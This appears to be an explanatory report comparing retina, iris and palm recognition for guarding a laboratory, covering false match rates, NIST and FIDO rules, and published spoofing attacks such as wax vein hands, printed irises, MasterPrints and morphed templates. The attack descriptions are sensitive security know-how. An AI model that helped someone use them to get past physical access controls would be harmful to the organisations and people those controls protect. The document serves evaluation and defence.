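| HD threshold | FMR predicted in 2004 | FMR measured by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 40 billion |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 24 million |
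| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 0.35 | 1 in 133,000 | 1 in 71,000 |

The earlier model fits another large data set much less well. In *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, Daugman (2005) used 632,500 irises from the United Arab Emirates' border control system. At a threshold of 0.302, he observed a false match rate of 1 in 8 million, while the model predicted less than 1 in a billion. Part of the difference may come from people enrolled under two names, whose matches would look like errors. Daugman later blamed such mistakes for exaggerated error rates in early databases. But the scores also had a wider spread of 0.034, equivalent to about 216 coin tosses instead of 249. Small changes in the spread greatly affect the false match rate this far into the tail, so a company should test a threshold on pictures from its own cameras before relying on the published odds.

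The number 249 also depends on how the iris is pictured and compared. *Iris Recognition* (2020) compared high-quality iris pictures pixel by pixel, without encoding, and found the equivalent of at least 536 independent tosses. The number fell as the resolution did, to 123 for the coarsest pictures.

There is no comparable formula for the FNMR, because the distance between two pictures of the same eye depends on the camera, the lighting and the person's cooperation. With one laboratory camera at a fixed distance, Daugman measured a mean of 0.019. With different cameras and conditions, the mean was 0.110, and the largest of 7,070 same-eye distances was 0.327. The smallest distance between different eyes, after rotation, was 0.329. A threshold between 0.327 and 0.329 would have made no errors on these pictures, but the gap is so narrow that new pictures could produce errors.

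### One template or ten thousand

These odds apply to a single comparison, and some systems make many. In verification, the researcher first claims an identity, for instance with her badge, and the system compares her eye with the one template stored under that name. In identification, the system searches all the enrolled templates for a match without her claiming an identity first. This is convenient at a door but gives a stranger many more chances of being wrongly accepted.

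The chance that a stranger does not match one particular template is 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that he matches none of N templates is (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 500 enrolled people, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 percent. With 10,000 people it is about 63 percent, so a reader that looks very good in verification would accept most of the strangers who tried it. The iris code produces far fewer false matches, as the last column shows for one eye per person and a threshold of 0.32.

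| Enrolled people | FMR of 1 in 10,000 | FMR of 1 in 26 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 in 26 million |
| 500 | 4.9% | about 1 in 52,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 1 in 2,600 |

The chance of a false match in a search of N people is roughly N times the false match rate (FMR), as long as the result is small. For a search of 10,000 people to be as safe as a single comparison with an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a company would need an FMR of about 1 in 100 million. The risk also grows with the number of searches, so Daugman, in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, recommends multiplying the size of the database by the number of searches in a given period and choosing the threshold based on the product. He considers a threshold of 0.32 safe for verification, but recommends 0.22 for comparing everyone in a country of 60 million with everyone else.

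The formula holds only if matches with different templates are independent, which they are not when some of the enrolled people resemble each other. Face recognition programs cannot tell identical twins apart, so a stranger who passes as one twin will probably pass as the other. False matches then cluster, and fewer strangers get in than the formula predicts. The product of N and the FMR, 5 percent for 500 people, is still an upper limit on a stranger's chance of getting in, if the FMR is correct for the people concerned.

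A search can also be used to keep people out, as the Emirates' border system did with people on a watch list. In such a system, a false non-match is the security failure because it lets a banned person through, and someone on the list may want to spoil their image to avoid a match.

### Repeated attempts

A stranger can also make several attempts to match one template. With n independent attempts, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^n. NIST's guidelines (Temoshok and colleagues) allow at most five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fake traits to the required standard. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with fake detection, it must turn off biometric login and offer another factor if one is already available. Agencies may set lower limits.

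At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a false match is about 0.05 percent after five attempts, 0.1 percent after ten, 0.5 percent after 50 and 1 percent after 100. The delays add 22.5 minutes to a run of 50 attempts and 45 minutes to a run of 100.

These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary stranger, because he presents the same eye each time, so his attempts are not independent. If its pattern is far from the researcher's on the first attempt, it will still be far from hers on the fiftieth, so his chance may stay close to 1 in 10,000. The formula does not apply at all to an attacker who changes something between attempts, such as the quality of a fake.

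Employees who have to try again face the same complication. If the FNMR is 5 percent and failures are independent, only 0.25 percent of employees will fail twice in a row. That may be about right when the cause is a blink, but it is much too low when the cause is an eye injury or a dirty lens. In NIST's May 2026 results for the iris program, failures were far from independent. If each eye had an independent 1.2 percent chance of a miss and one matching eye were enough, the program would miss both eyes in about 0.014 percent of searches. NIST measured 0.51 percent. One likely reason is that a camera often photographs both eyes at the same moment, so a blink or movement spoils both pictures.

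### One threshold for everyone

The July 2025 guidelines, NIST Special Publication 800-63B-4, also limit the error rates. For every demographic group, a biometric system must have an FMR no higher than 1 in 10,000, the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try. Testers must consider sex and skin tone where these affect performance. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, an FNMR below 5 percent. An agency may use biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and must always offer an alternative that does not use biometrics. The rules cover logins to government systems over a network, and other organizations may choose to adopt them. They do not cover doors, so they do not apply to an iris reader at a laboratory entrance.

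Showing that a system meets the FMR limit requires many test subjects. The FIDO Alliance's stricter certification levels use at least 245 subjects, who form 29,890 pairs. The less strict levels use 25 subjects, who form only 300 pairs. Since 300 pairs are too few to show an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory tests for a rate of 1 percent, and the vendor has to document the lower rate itself. Up to four fingers or both eyes of one person can count as separate subjects, so a test may involve far fewer people than subjects.

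A good average can hide a poor result for one group. NIST measures this by dividing the worst-off group's FMR by the geometric mean across groups, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. If a system has a mean FMR of 1 in 10,000 and a ratio of 3, the worst-off group has an FMR of about 1 in 3,300, and the system fails. NIST requires a single fixed threshold because it considers separate thresholds for different groups infeasible. The vendor therefore has to make the threshold stricter for everyone, which increases false non-matches across all groups.

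Daugman and colleagues looked for such differences in iris recognition, using 1,648 pictures from the Nigerian universities, each of a different eye. Many of these irises have a coarser texture, with craters instead of fine fibers, and coarser patterns contain less random variation. Comparisons between them corresponded to 228 coin tosses, against 260 for an American database with very few Black participants. A slightly lower threshold would make up for the difference, since 0.38 for the Nigerian eyes gave about the same protection against false matches as 0.39 for the American ones.

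Daugman and colleagues report that NIST's measure is near 1.1 for Daugman's iris code but reaches 2 or 3 for some newer deep learning programs, which derive their features from training pictures. Daugman has an obvious interest in the comparison, though the measurements are NIST's. The study had only one usable picture of each eye, so it could not measure false non-matches. NIST's 2026 results for one program help fill this gap by showing that race, sex and eye color were poor predictors of whether a search would miss the right person. That finding covers only Black and white people, because there was too little data on other groups.

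A large relative difference in FMR may have little practical effect when the threshold is strict enough. Daugman's figures for a threshold of 0.28 imply an FMR of about 1 in 13 billion for eyes with 225 bits of variation and 1 in 750 billion for eyes with 265. The first rate is nearly 60 times the second, but both are too low to matter at a company's front door. A difference that large would matter a great deal for a face or palm reader that only just met NIST's limit.

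### Strangers and attackers

All these false match rates come from tests in which nobody tries to deceive the system. Testers compare people's samples with other people's templates, and standards bodies call the participants "zero-effort" impostors. The FIDO Alliance warns that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, and Temoshok and colleagues list this among their reasons for not accepting a biometric match on its own.

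Lowering the threshold from 0.32 to 0.28 makes a stranger thousands of times less likely to be accepted as the researcher, but it does not stop a good copy of her iris. After rotation, a stranger's code usually differs from hers in about 46 percent of its bits, while a copy's might differ in only about 11 percent, as a new picture of her real eye would. An attacker may be able to make such a copy, because iris patterns are not secret and a high-resolution camera can record them. He can also feed forged data into the system behind the camera. Resistance to these attacks must be tested separately.

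An attacker can also choose whom to impersonate. A company with 500 employees has 124,750 possible pairs, so at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 it should expect about 12 pairs who match each other's templates. This is normally harmless in verification because employees claim their own identities. But an insider who learned that he matched a colleague with access to the model weights would need only that colleague's badge to impersonate her.

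## Retina, iris and palm recognition compared

The researcher's company uses an iris camera, but it could have chosen a palm reader. In the 1980s, the only commercial device that could recognize her by her eye was a retinal scanner. The three devices differ in which part of the body they examine, how often they fail, how easily a stranger can photograph that part without her knowledge, and whether they are still sold.

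### What each sensor sees

The iris is at the front of the eye, where a camera can photograph its furrows, pits and ridges. The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, visible only with special optics. A retinal scanner shines a weak infrared beam through the pupil and measures the light that returns. Blood vessels absorb more of this light than the tissue around them, so the reflection dims wherever the beam crosses one.

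People, including trade journalists, often confuse retinal and iris scanning. In 2013, Biometric Update's *Retinal Scan Technology* retracted a sentence that said retinal scanners were used in prisons, cash machines and welfare offices, explaining that those places used iris scanners. The correction was probably too broad, because in 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Biometric Systems Provide Security by Reading Physical Signs* had listed jails and the Illinois welfare program among the customers of EyeDentify, the main maker of retinal scanners.

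Retinal scanners and iris cameras can usually be told apart by their working distance. Users had to hold an eye within a few centimeters of the lens of EyeDentify's retinal scanner, while some iris cameras work from 75 centimeters away. Hájek and Drahanský explain in *Recognition-Based on Eye Biometrics* (2019) that an iris can be photographed from a few meters away, but capturing an image of a retina requires the person's cooperation. A buyer who mistakes an iris camera for a retinal scanner will therefore overestimate how hard the trait is to copy.

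Some palm readers photograph the lines and creases on the skin, which are visible in ordinary light. Others use near-infrared light, which penetrates a little way into the hand. Blood in the veins absorbs it, so the veins appear as a dark branching pattern. Amazon's reader combined the two methods. Hand geometry is an older method that measures only the shape of the hand, so test results for it do not apply to palm lines or veins.

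### The rise and end of retinal scanning

Two eye specialists, Carleton Simon and Isidore Goldstein, discovered in 1935 that the pattern of blood vessels in the retina differs from person to person. Twenty years later Paul Tower found that it differs even between identical twins. Robert Hill, the founder of EyeDentify, had the idea for an automatic scanner in 1975. Other companies tried to adapt medical eye cameras, but these were expensive and hard to line up with the eye, and their visible light was uncomfortable. Infrared light avoided the discomfort and, because it does not make the pupil shrink, let the scanner capture more of the retina. EyeDentify had a working prototype in 1981 and released the self-contained EyeDentification System 7.5 about four years later.

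The user held her eye about 15 millimeters above the lens and looked at a green target. The device scanned in a circle because reflections from the cornea, the clear front of the eye, would have spoiled the center of the image. One version of the template had 96 four-bit contrast values, a total of 48 bytes. To allow for a tilted head, the software tried rotating each new scan by a few degrees and kept the best match, much as iris software does.

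It scored each comparison by correlation, from −1 for opposite patterns to +1 for identical ones, and in practice about 0.7 was enough for a match. EyeDentify reported that comparisons between different eyes had a mean score of 0.144 and a standard deviation of 0.117, in roughly a bell curve. The threshold was therefore this far above the mean:

(0.7 − 0.144) / 0.117 ≈ 4.75 standard deviations

A bell curve puts about one comparison in a million above that point, the false match rate EyeDentify claimed. The company also advertised a rate of one in a trillion when its scanner checked both eyes, which is one in a million multiplied by itself. Both figures are the vendor's extrapolations. The first assumes that the bell curve holds far into the tail, where Daugman's model of iris scores fit the Emirates' data poorly. The second assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent. Even if the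 first figure is right, a search of 3,000 templates, the capacity of EyeDentify's last model, would have about a 0.3 percent chance of falsely matching a stranger.

The company's customers included banks, foreign governments, NASA, the CIA, the jails and the welfare program. According to Wayman's *A (condensed) Modern History of Biometric Testing in the US*, the Naval Postgraduate School's access control laboratory worked from 1984 to 1994 on retinal scanning for entry to SCIFs, the secure rooms where US officials handle classified intelligence.

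Demand for retinal scanners later dwindled. Between 2000 and 2005, the US Army's Biometric Fusion Center assessed 56 commercial biometric products, of which 25 used fingerprints and one used the retina. EyeDentify's last known scanner, the ICAM 2001, left the market because it cost too much. Retinal Technologies promised a handheld scanner that would cost $50 and work from up to three feet away, but Hájek and Drahanský found no further information about it and suspected it was only marketing. By 2019, they knew of no retinal recognition system in practical use.

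### Sandia's test of six devices

The best independent evidence on retinal scanning comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which tested security equipment for the US Department of Energy. *A Performance Evaluation of Biometric Identification Devices* (Holmes, Maxwell and Wright, 1990) describes tests of an EyeDentify retinal scanner, a fingerprint reader, a hand-shape reader, a signature tablet and two voice systems. Sandia published a full report under the same title in 1991.

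The tests began in November 1989. Nearly 100 Sandia employees enrolled on every device, and about 80 of them remained fairly active. Sandia offered treats and a drawing for a free lunch to keep them coming. For three months, the volunteers tried to get the devices to recognize them. Sandia treated all of a user's tries on one device within five minutes as a single attempt, and counted only the first three tries. Each volunteer then entered every other volunteer's PIN and presented their own eye, hand, finger, voice or signature, without trying to imitate anyone.

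Hájek and Drahanský report that the retinal scanner made no false accepts and rejected genuine users in less than 1 percent of three-try attempts. They say there were hundreds of volunteers, which does not match Sandia's own account. They are also unsure how objective the result was, because biometric testing was at an early stage.

The test recorded no false accepts, but it was too small to show that the scanner met NIST's current limit of 1 in 10,000, let alone EyeDentify's claim of 1 in a million. If 80 volunteers each posed as the other 79, they made 6,320 attempts. Even with a true error rate of 1 in 2,100, that many independent attempts would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no false accepts.

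The low rate of false rejections also came from favorable conditions. Sandia trained the volunteers, left out the first few weeks of results and re-enrolled some people whom a device recognized poorly. Volunteers could also mark an attempt as invalid if they had made a mistake. This was a reasonable way to measure how the devices performed with practiced users, but a company with new employees and visitors should expect more rejections.

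Sandia timed each attempt from the moment the user touched the device until the device gave its decision. The volunteers did not know that anyone was timing them, so they had no reason to hurry.

| Device | Average time | Fastest times |
|---|---|---|
| Hand shape | 5 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Fingerprint | 6.6 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
| Voice (Ecco) | 6.6 seconds, for one try | About 5 seconds |
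| Retina | 7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Signature | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Voice (Alpha Microsystems) | 19.5 seconds | 13 seconds |

The retinal scanner's average time included retries and the time some users took to remove their glasses. The extra two seconds compared with the hand reader would hardly bother one researcher, but if 500 employees came through the same door every morning, the retinal scanner would take about 58 minutes to check them all and the hand reader about 42.

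Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to how a system performs once installed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hand geometry field application data analysis* reports that a hand reader performed significantly differently in the field than expected from laboratory tests. Wayman's history includes an example from 1977, in which a handwriting system wrongly accepted 1.7 percent of impostors in the laboratory and 5.6 percent in the field.

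### Why organizations stopped using retinal scanners

The retinal scanner's main problem was probably difficulty of use rather than accuracy. Users had to place an eye very close to the lens and in line with the target. Holmes and colleagues found that the scanner worked poorly with glasses, but some users could not see the target well enough without them. People with strong astigmatism may be unable to focus on the target at all, so the system cannot create a proper template for them. The beam also has to pass through the pupil on its way in and out. In daylight the pupil shrinks and the returning light may be too weak, which made the scanner unreliable outdoors.

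According to its specifications, the ICAM 2001 rejected 12.4 percent of genuine users on the first try but only 0.4 percent after three tries. With 2,000 logins a day, 248 would fail at first, and eight would still fail after the third try. If the failures had been independent, the rate after three tries would have been 0.124³, or about 0.2 percent. The rate was twice that, so some people had persistent trouble. But most of the failures disappeared when the user tried again.

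Illness can cause longer-lasting problems with retina scans. Cataracts can hide the blood vessels from the scanner, and diabetes, glaucoma, high blood pressure and heart disease can change their pattern. An employee with one of these conditions may need to enroll again or use another method.

The same images can give an employer medical information. Doctors examine the retina for signs of chronic conditions such as congestive heart failure and hardening of the arteries, and Biometric Update reports that AIDS, malaria and leukemia also affect the eyes. EyeDentify's 96 contrast values contain far less information than a photograph of the retina, but if a modern scanner took a full picture, employees would have to trust the company to delete it or keep it from anyone who might misuse it.

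Many people also feared that a laser would damage their eyes, but EyeDentify's devices used weak infrared light, not a laser. Cutrer, who describes the system in Laser Focus World's *Biometrics moves from the big screen to real life*, compared the light's strength to that of the light from an open refrigerator. Users still had to put an eye almost against the machine, and some found the ICAM intrusive.

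Finally, the optics were expensive. In a 1984 Sandia price list that Wayman reproduces, a retinal scanner costs $50,000, a fingerprint reader $10,000 and a voice system $7,000. Hájek and Drahanský give a release price of only $2,500 for the System 7.5, which is hard to reconcile with the Sandia figure, but they still expect retinal scanners always to cost more than fingerprint or voice readers.

### Iris recognition in NIST's tests

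Iris cameras avoided much of this trouble. The eye specialists Leonard Flom and Aran Safir patented the idea of iris recognition in 1987 and later asked Daugman to develop the software. The first commercial product appeared in 1995. Quinn and colleagues describe rapid growth in the industry since the patent expired in 2005. By 2013 India had collected iris images from hundreds of millions of residents to help distribute government resources.

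Iris recognition has enough suppliers to make independent comparison possible. In *IREX 10*, the current round of NIST's iris tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on images the developers do not have. NIST sets each program to the same rate of false matches and compares how many enrolled people each one fails to recognize.

| Test | People enrolled | Eyes used | Searches with a wrong match | Enrolled people missed |
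|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREX IV, 2013 | 1.6 million | One | A "reasonably selective" setting | Under 1.5% for some programs |
| IREX IX, 2018 | 160,000 | Both | 0.1% | 0.67% for the best program |
| IREX 10, May 2026 | 500,000 | Both | 0.1% | 0.61% for one program |

The results do not show a clear trend, because the pictures and the size of the database changed between tests. The difference between the last two miss rates is also within the margin of error. The 2026 figure is not the best in its round. Biometric Update's *Neurotechnology takes top spot in NIST iris recognition evaluation* reports that Neurotechnology had the lowest miss rates when NIST counted how often a program ranked the right person first.

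Wrong matches occur in 0.1 percent of searches, but each search compares the stranger with 500,000 people, so the rate for a single comparison is roughly 0.001/500,000, or 1 in 500 million. If the researcher shows a badge first, the system needs to compare the scan with only one person's record, so the company can use a looser threshold.

Hájek and Drahanský cite a much lower probability, 1 in 10^78, that two irises have the same texture. That figure does not account for the matching threshold, so it is useless for choosing a camera.

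Bad pictures caused nearly all the misses by the best programs in the 2013 test. In the current test, when Neurotechnology's program gave a picture the lowest possible quality score, it missed the right person more than half the time. NIST can't retake its pictures, but a camera at a laboratory door can take another one, so employees who cooperate should be missed less often than in NIST's tests.

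The program from May 2026 searched the 500,000 people in 0.24 seconds but took 3.5 seconds to turn the pictures of both eyes into a template. NIST's rules for the test's reopening on November 30 limit this step to two seconds per picture. Hájek and Drahanský list one complete device that identifies a person in one to two seconds and another that photographs the face and both irises in two to three seconds.

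A company can also save time by checking the second eye only when the first gives no clear match. In the 2013 test, this was about as accurate as always using both eyes, and the programs needed the second eye in 1 to 2 percent of searches.

The 2026 program had no failures to enroll, but the software worked on existing pictures. The result therefore excludes failures at the camera, such as those that glasses and poor focus caused at the Nigerian universities.

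### Amazon's claims about palm recognition

Amazon (2023) made the best-known accuracy claim for palm recognition when it launched One Enterprise, a workplace version of its Amazon One palm reader. It said the reader was 99.9999 percent accurate, "even more accurate than scanning two irises", and later said it was 100 times more accurate than scanning two irises. Biometric Update's *Amazon's One palm biometrics readers for businesses get a lukewarm introduction* noted that Amazon offered no evidence for its accuracy figure.

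The claim is also too vague to check. If Amazon meant one false match per million comparisons between different people, the iris program in NIST's 2026 test had a false match rate about 500 times lower, and a buyer would also need to know Amazon's false rejection rate. If Amazon meant one error of any kind per million uses, its reader's error rate was thousands of times lower than that of the iris program, which missed about 0.6 percent of enrolled people.

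Amazon also said that it had had no false positives in millions of interactions among hundreds of thousands of enrolled identities. EyeDentify had similarly claimed that nobody had ever reported a false accept at its recommended settings. Such records depend on somebody noticing the error. A shopper may notice a stranger's purchase on her bill, but an employee is unlikely to know that a stranger opened a door in her name. Most of Amazon's interactions also presumably came from enrolled customers, whose own templates would normally be the best match, so they provide little information about how often the reader accepts people who are not enrolled.

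In 2024 Amazon began letting people enroll by photographing their palms with a phone. Its software compared the phone picture with the palm and vein images from the reader. This was convenient, but it showed that an ordinary camera can record enough of the palm's surface to identify someone, and people expose the same lines when they wave or reach for a cup. The veins are harder to photograph secretly because the camera needs infrared light. A laboratory that holds model weights should enroll people in person rather than from home, so that it can check whose palm it is recording.

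### From Whole Foods to the office door

Amazon introduced Amazon One in 2020 at two of its convenience stores near its Seattle headquarters, where customers held a palm over a reader to enter or pay. It spread to stadiums, airports and other retailers, and in 2023 to more than 500 Whole Foods stores. Amazon One Enterprise let companies link an employee's palm to a badge, employee number or PIN, and use palm scans to control access to software as well as doors.

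Artists objected to the use of Amazon One, Amazon's palm recognition service, at the Red Rocks Amphitheatre near Denver in 2022. A proposed class action in 2023 accused Amazon and Starbucks of misusing customers' biometric data. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon bids farewell to palm biometrics, discontinues Amazon One for retail*.

Early in 2026 Amazon announced that it would end the retail service on June 3, citing "limited customer adoption". GeekWire (2026) reported this decision together with Amazon's decision to close all 72 Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores. Patients could still check in by palm at existing healthcare locations until further notice. Amazon's spokesperson described the discontinued product as a service for "facility access and payment", which suggests that the workplace version ended too.

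Amazon had hoped to guard more sensitive places with One Enterprise. ChannelE2E named data centers among the sites where it could control access, though a vendor's list of suitable buildings does not show that any data center installed it. One that did would face the supplier problem that Rose and colleagues describe for zero trust products. Amazon promised to delete all customer data after the service ended, so the operator would need new readers and have to re-enroll everyone.

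Iris recognition depends less on one company, and its main uses are on a much larger scale than controlling entry to a laboratory. NIST lists prison management, border security and the distribution of resources. Hájek and Drahanský report thousands of installations worldwide of a single wall-mounted iris camera, the iCAM D1000. Of the three methods, iris recognition has the strongest case for a company choosing a reader today, because independent tests support its accuracy and several suppliers compete to provide it. Its main weakness in this comparison is that a stranger can photograph the iris from a distance.

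| | Retina | Iris | Palm lines and veins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No false accepts and under 1% false rejections after three tries, in Sandia's small test | 0.61% of enrolled people missed, with wrong matches in 0.1% of searches (NIST, both eyes, 500,000 people) | 99.9999%, an Amazon claim without supporting data |
| Speed | About 7 seconds, including retries | About 1 to 3 seconds for some commercial devices | Under 1 second, according to Amazon |
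| Enrollment failures | Rate unknown; strong astigmatism and cataracts can prevent enrollment | None for one program on existing pictures; glasses and poor focus can cause failures at the camera | Rate unknown |
| Covert capture | Very difficult without the person's cooperation | Possible from a few meters away | Easy for surface lines; harder for veins, which need infrared light |
| Stability over time | Good in healthy eyes; several diseases can change the pattern | Good from about age two; eye injuries can change the pattern | Probably good in adults; injuries can change the surface lines |
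| Availability | No system known to be in practical use by 2019 | Several competing suppliers | Amazon One withdrawn from retail in June 2026 but kept at existing healthcare sites |

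## How biometric readers are deceived

An attacker can interfere with the iris check at any stage between the researcher's eye and the unlocked laboratory door. *Audio-Visual Biometric Recognition and Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) describes nine points of attack from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a printed iris. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds forged data into the system behind the sensor, so no one has to be in front of the camera. An attacker can also force or bribe an authorized researcher to present her own eye.

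Most presentation attackers are impostors, who want to pass as someone else. Others, such as people on a watch list, only want to avoid recognition, and the standard calls them concealers. Impostors are the main concern at a laboratory door.

### A wax hand and other copies

In December 2018, Jan Krissler and Julian Albrecht deceived vein readers with a wax model of a hand at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig. Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof biometric palm vein recognition system with inexpensive fake* reports that they took 2,500 pictures over 30 days to get a usable image of the veins. Krissler said such pictures could be taken from five meters away, so the need for infrared light protects veins less than it seems to.

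According to Silicon UK's *Fake Wax Hand Cracks Vein Authentication*, the fake wax hand worked on readers from Hitachi and Fujitsu, which reportedly account for 95 percent of the vein recognition market. The same article puts the chance of two people sharing a vein pattern at one in 34 billion, but that figure is irrelevant to an attacker who copies the pattern. *Venenerkennung hacken*, the slides for the talk by Julian and starbug (Krissler's pseudonym), lists hospitals, cash machines and Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, as places to find vein readers.

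BioSec, a Hungarian company that sells palm vein systems, disputed the result in Identity Week's *Company refutes potential hack of palm vein scanner*. It objected that the researchers had used an outdated demonstration program at its lowest security level, that the program had accepted only a few of the attempts, and that nobody had supervised the enrollment. BioSec had a commercial interest in disputing the result, but its objection about the security level is fair. The demonstration showed that a wax hand could work, but it didn't measure how often one would work on a properly configured reader.

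In the laboratory study *On the Vulnerability of Palm Vein Recognition to Spoofing Attacks*, Tome and Marcel (2015) printed vein images of 50 people and presented them to a palm vein reader that had no fake detection. The most accurate version of the recognition software accepted 65 percent of the fakes. Tome, Vanoni and Marcel (2014) reported an 86 percent success rate for printed finger vein images.

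The palm figure is probably too high for a well-configured product. Tome and Marcel started with good images from the same type of sensor, and they set the threshold so loosely that 3.3 percent of ordinary strangers also got in, over 300 times NIST's limit. Their comparison of software versions is more worrying, because one image-processing step reduced the ordinary error rate from 5.3 to 3.3 percent but raised the acceptance of fakes from 44 to 65 percent. A vendor can therefore make a reader easier to deceive while making it more accurate in normal use.

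Irises and fingerprints can also be copied from photographs. Adam Czajka, who studies how to detect fake irises, said in Biometric Update's *Biometrics researcher developing new iris liveness detection technologies* that a printout was enough to fool some commercial systems in his laboratory, but he gave no success rate. Krissler had earlier used an ordinary camera to obtain fingerprints from people at public events, according to the Chaos Computer Club's announcement *Fingerprint Biometrics hacked again* (46halbe, 2014).

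### Fingerprints that match many people

The attackers in these examples needed a copy of one particular person's trait, but an attacker can instead use a MasterPrint, a partial fingerprint that matches many people.

The attack exploits the small sensors common on phones, which capture only part of a fingerprint. The phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. As *DeepMasterPrints* (2017) explains, if a user enrolls *n* fingers with *k* partial prints each, an attacker has *n* × *k* chances of a match at each try. Two fingers with ten partial prints each give the attacker 20 chances.

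In the original research, a print counted as a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4 percent of the other people in the database. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) reports that the five best prints together matched 26 percent of users in data from one type of sensor and 65 percent in data from another. *DeepMasterPrints* used artificially generated prints instead of searching only among real ones. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) looked for sets of prints that would together match as many users as possible, because most systems allow several tries.

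*PrintListener* (2024) added information about the target, taken from the sound of a finger rubbing against a surface. Within five tries, its prints matched 49 to 54 percent of users when the system's false accept rate was 0.1 percent, and 8 to 10 percent when it was 0.01 percent. Even at the stricter rate, the attack was more than 150 times as likely to succeed as five independent tries by an ordinary stranger.

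Partial fingerprints were much more vulnerable than complete ones in the *PrintListener* experiments. An iris camera that captures most of the iris should be less exposed to this kind of attack, although this is an inference from fingerprints, not a test result.

### Generated faces and irises

Software can now generate a convincing picture of an eye that belongs to nobody. Such a picture will not normally get a stranger through the researcher's door, because it also has to match her template. It would be more useful for enrolling under a false identity.

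A morph, which blends the traits of two people, is more dangerous because it may match both of them. If a company enrolled a morphed iris under a researcher's name, she and an accomplice might both be able to use the account. Faces are easier to imitate because an attacker can often find pictures of the person online. In August 2023, the FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos, which imitate a real person, to the attacks in its laboratory tests.

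### The missing evidence on retinal scanners

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a fake retina comparable to the wax hand. That is weak evidence that retinal scanners are secure, because Sandia's test did not include fakes and researchers have had little reason to attack the scanners since they went out of use.

An attacker's main obstacle is getting an image of the retina without the person's cooperation. But eye doctors photograph retinas routinely, so he might steal a picture from a clinic. It is unknown whether one of EyeDentify's scanners would have accepted an artificial eye made from such a picture. The scanner measured reflected light only around a circle, so a fake might not have needed to reproduce the whole retina.

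A company that wanted to test a new retinal scanner would also have little guidance. The fake-detection rules from Temoshok and colleagues cover irises, fingerprints and faces, but not retinas or palms. The FIDO Alliance requires laboratories to get approval for their choice of fakes before testing a trait that its rules do not cover.

### How fake detection works

Presentation attack detection means automatically telling real traits from fakes. One method measures reflectance, because skin, paper and screens reflect visible and infrared light differently. Another looks for signs of life, such as blood flow. A dark line in an infrared picture can look like a vein even if no blood is moving through it. Krissler and Albrecht's slides cite research on using a laser to detect blood flow in fingers.

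A third method, challenge and response, requires the user to react to something unpredictable. The system might show a moving dot and check whether the user's gaze follows it, or change the light and measure the user's pupil. Nourmohammadi Khiarak (2021), in *Presentation Attack Detection Methods based on Gaze Tracking and Pupil Dynamic*, considers such tests more secure than other methods for contactless readers. A printed eye cannot respond, but the test takes time and requires the user to cooperate.

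Giving a detector more information can make it less accurate. In *GBU-Palm*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on videos of real palms, printed copies and copies shown on screens. Adding infrared to color video cut one detector's average error from 8.0 to 4.1 percent in unfamiliar lighting, but raised another's from 19.7 to 23.0 percent in familiar lighting. Two of the four worked about as well when the video frames were shuffled, so they made little or no use of how the palm moved. A vendor's statement that its detector analyzes infrared video is therefore weak evidence of how well it works.

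### How laboratories score it

A detector can make two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes that it classifies as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as fakes.

To get through the door, an impostor's fake must get past the detector and match the person being impersonated. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks with one kind of fake that the whole system accepts. If a detector misses 20 percent of wax hands and the recognition software matches 40 percent of those to the person being impersonated, the IAPAR for wax hands is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent.

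*LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fingerprint contest, shows why a buyer also needs to see the error rate for genuine users.

| Entry | Fakes missed by the detector (APCER) | Fakes accepted by the whole system (IAPAR) | Genuine users refused (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 16.4% | 0.22% | 99.7% |
| JIIOV | 27.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 96.2% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

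UNIFESP's system accepted almost no fakes, but only because it rejected almost everyone, including genuine users. None of the three systems would meet both of NIST's recommendations, which are to accept fewer than 7 percent of fakes (IAPAR) and wrongly reject fewer than 5 percent of genuine attempts (FNMR).

Commercial tests can look much better. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test of face recognition on an Iris ID device. The laboratory made 150 attacks with each of five kinds of fake, and the device accepted none of the 750. This result applies only to face recognition, not to irises. It also leaves some uncertainty about each kind of fake, because a fake that worked 2 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing in all 150 attacks, if the attacks were independent.

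### What a 7 percent target allows

NIST recommends, but does not require, an IAPAR below 0.07. Suppose an attacker has stolen the researcher's badge and made a copy of her iris that the system accepts 7 percent of the time, right at the limit. If his tries are independent, his chance of getting in at least once in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.07)^n

| Tries | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
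| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

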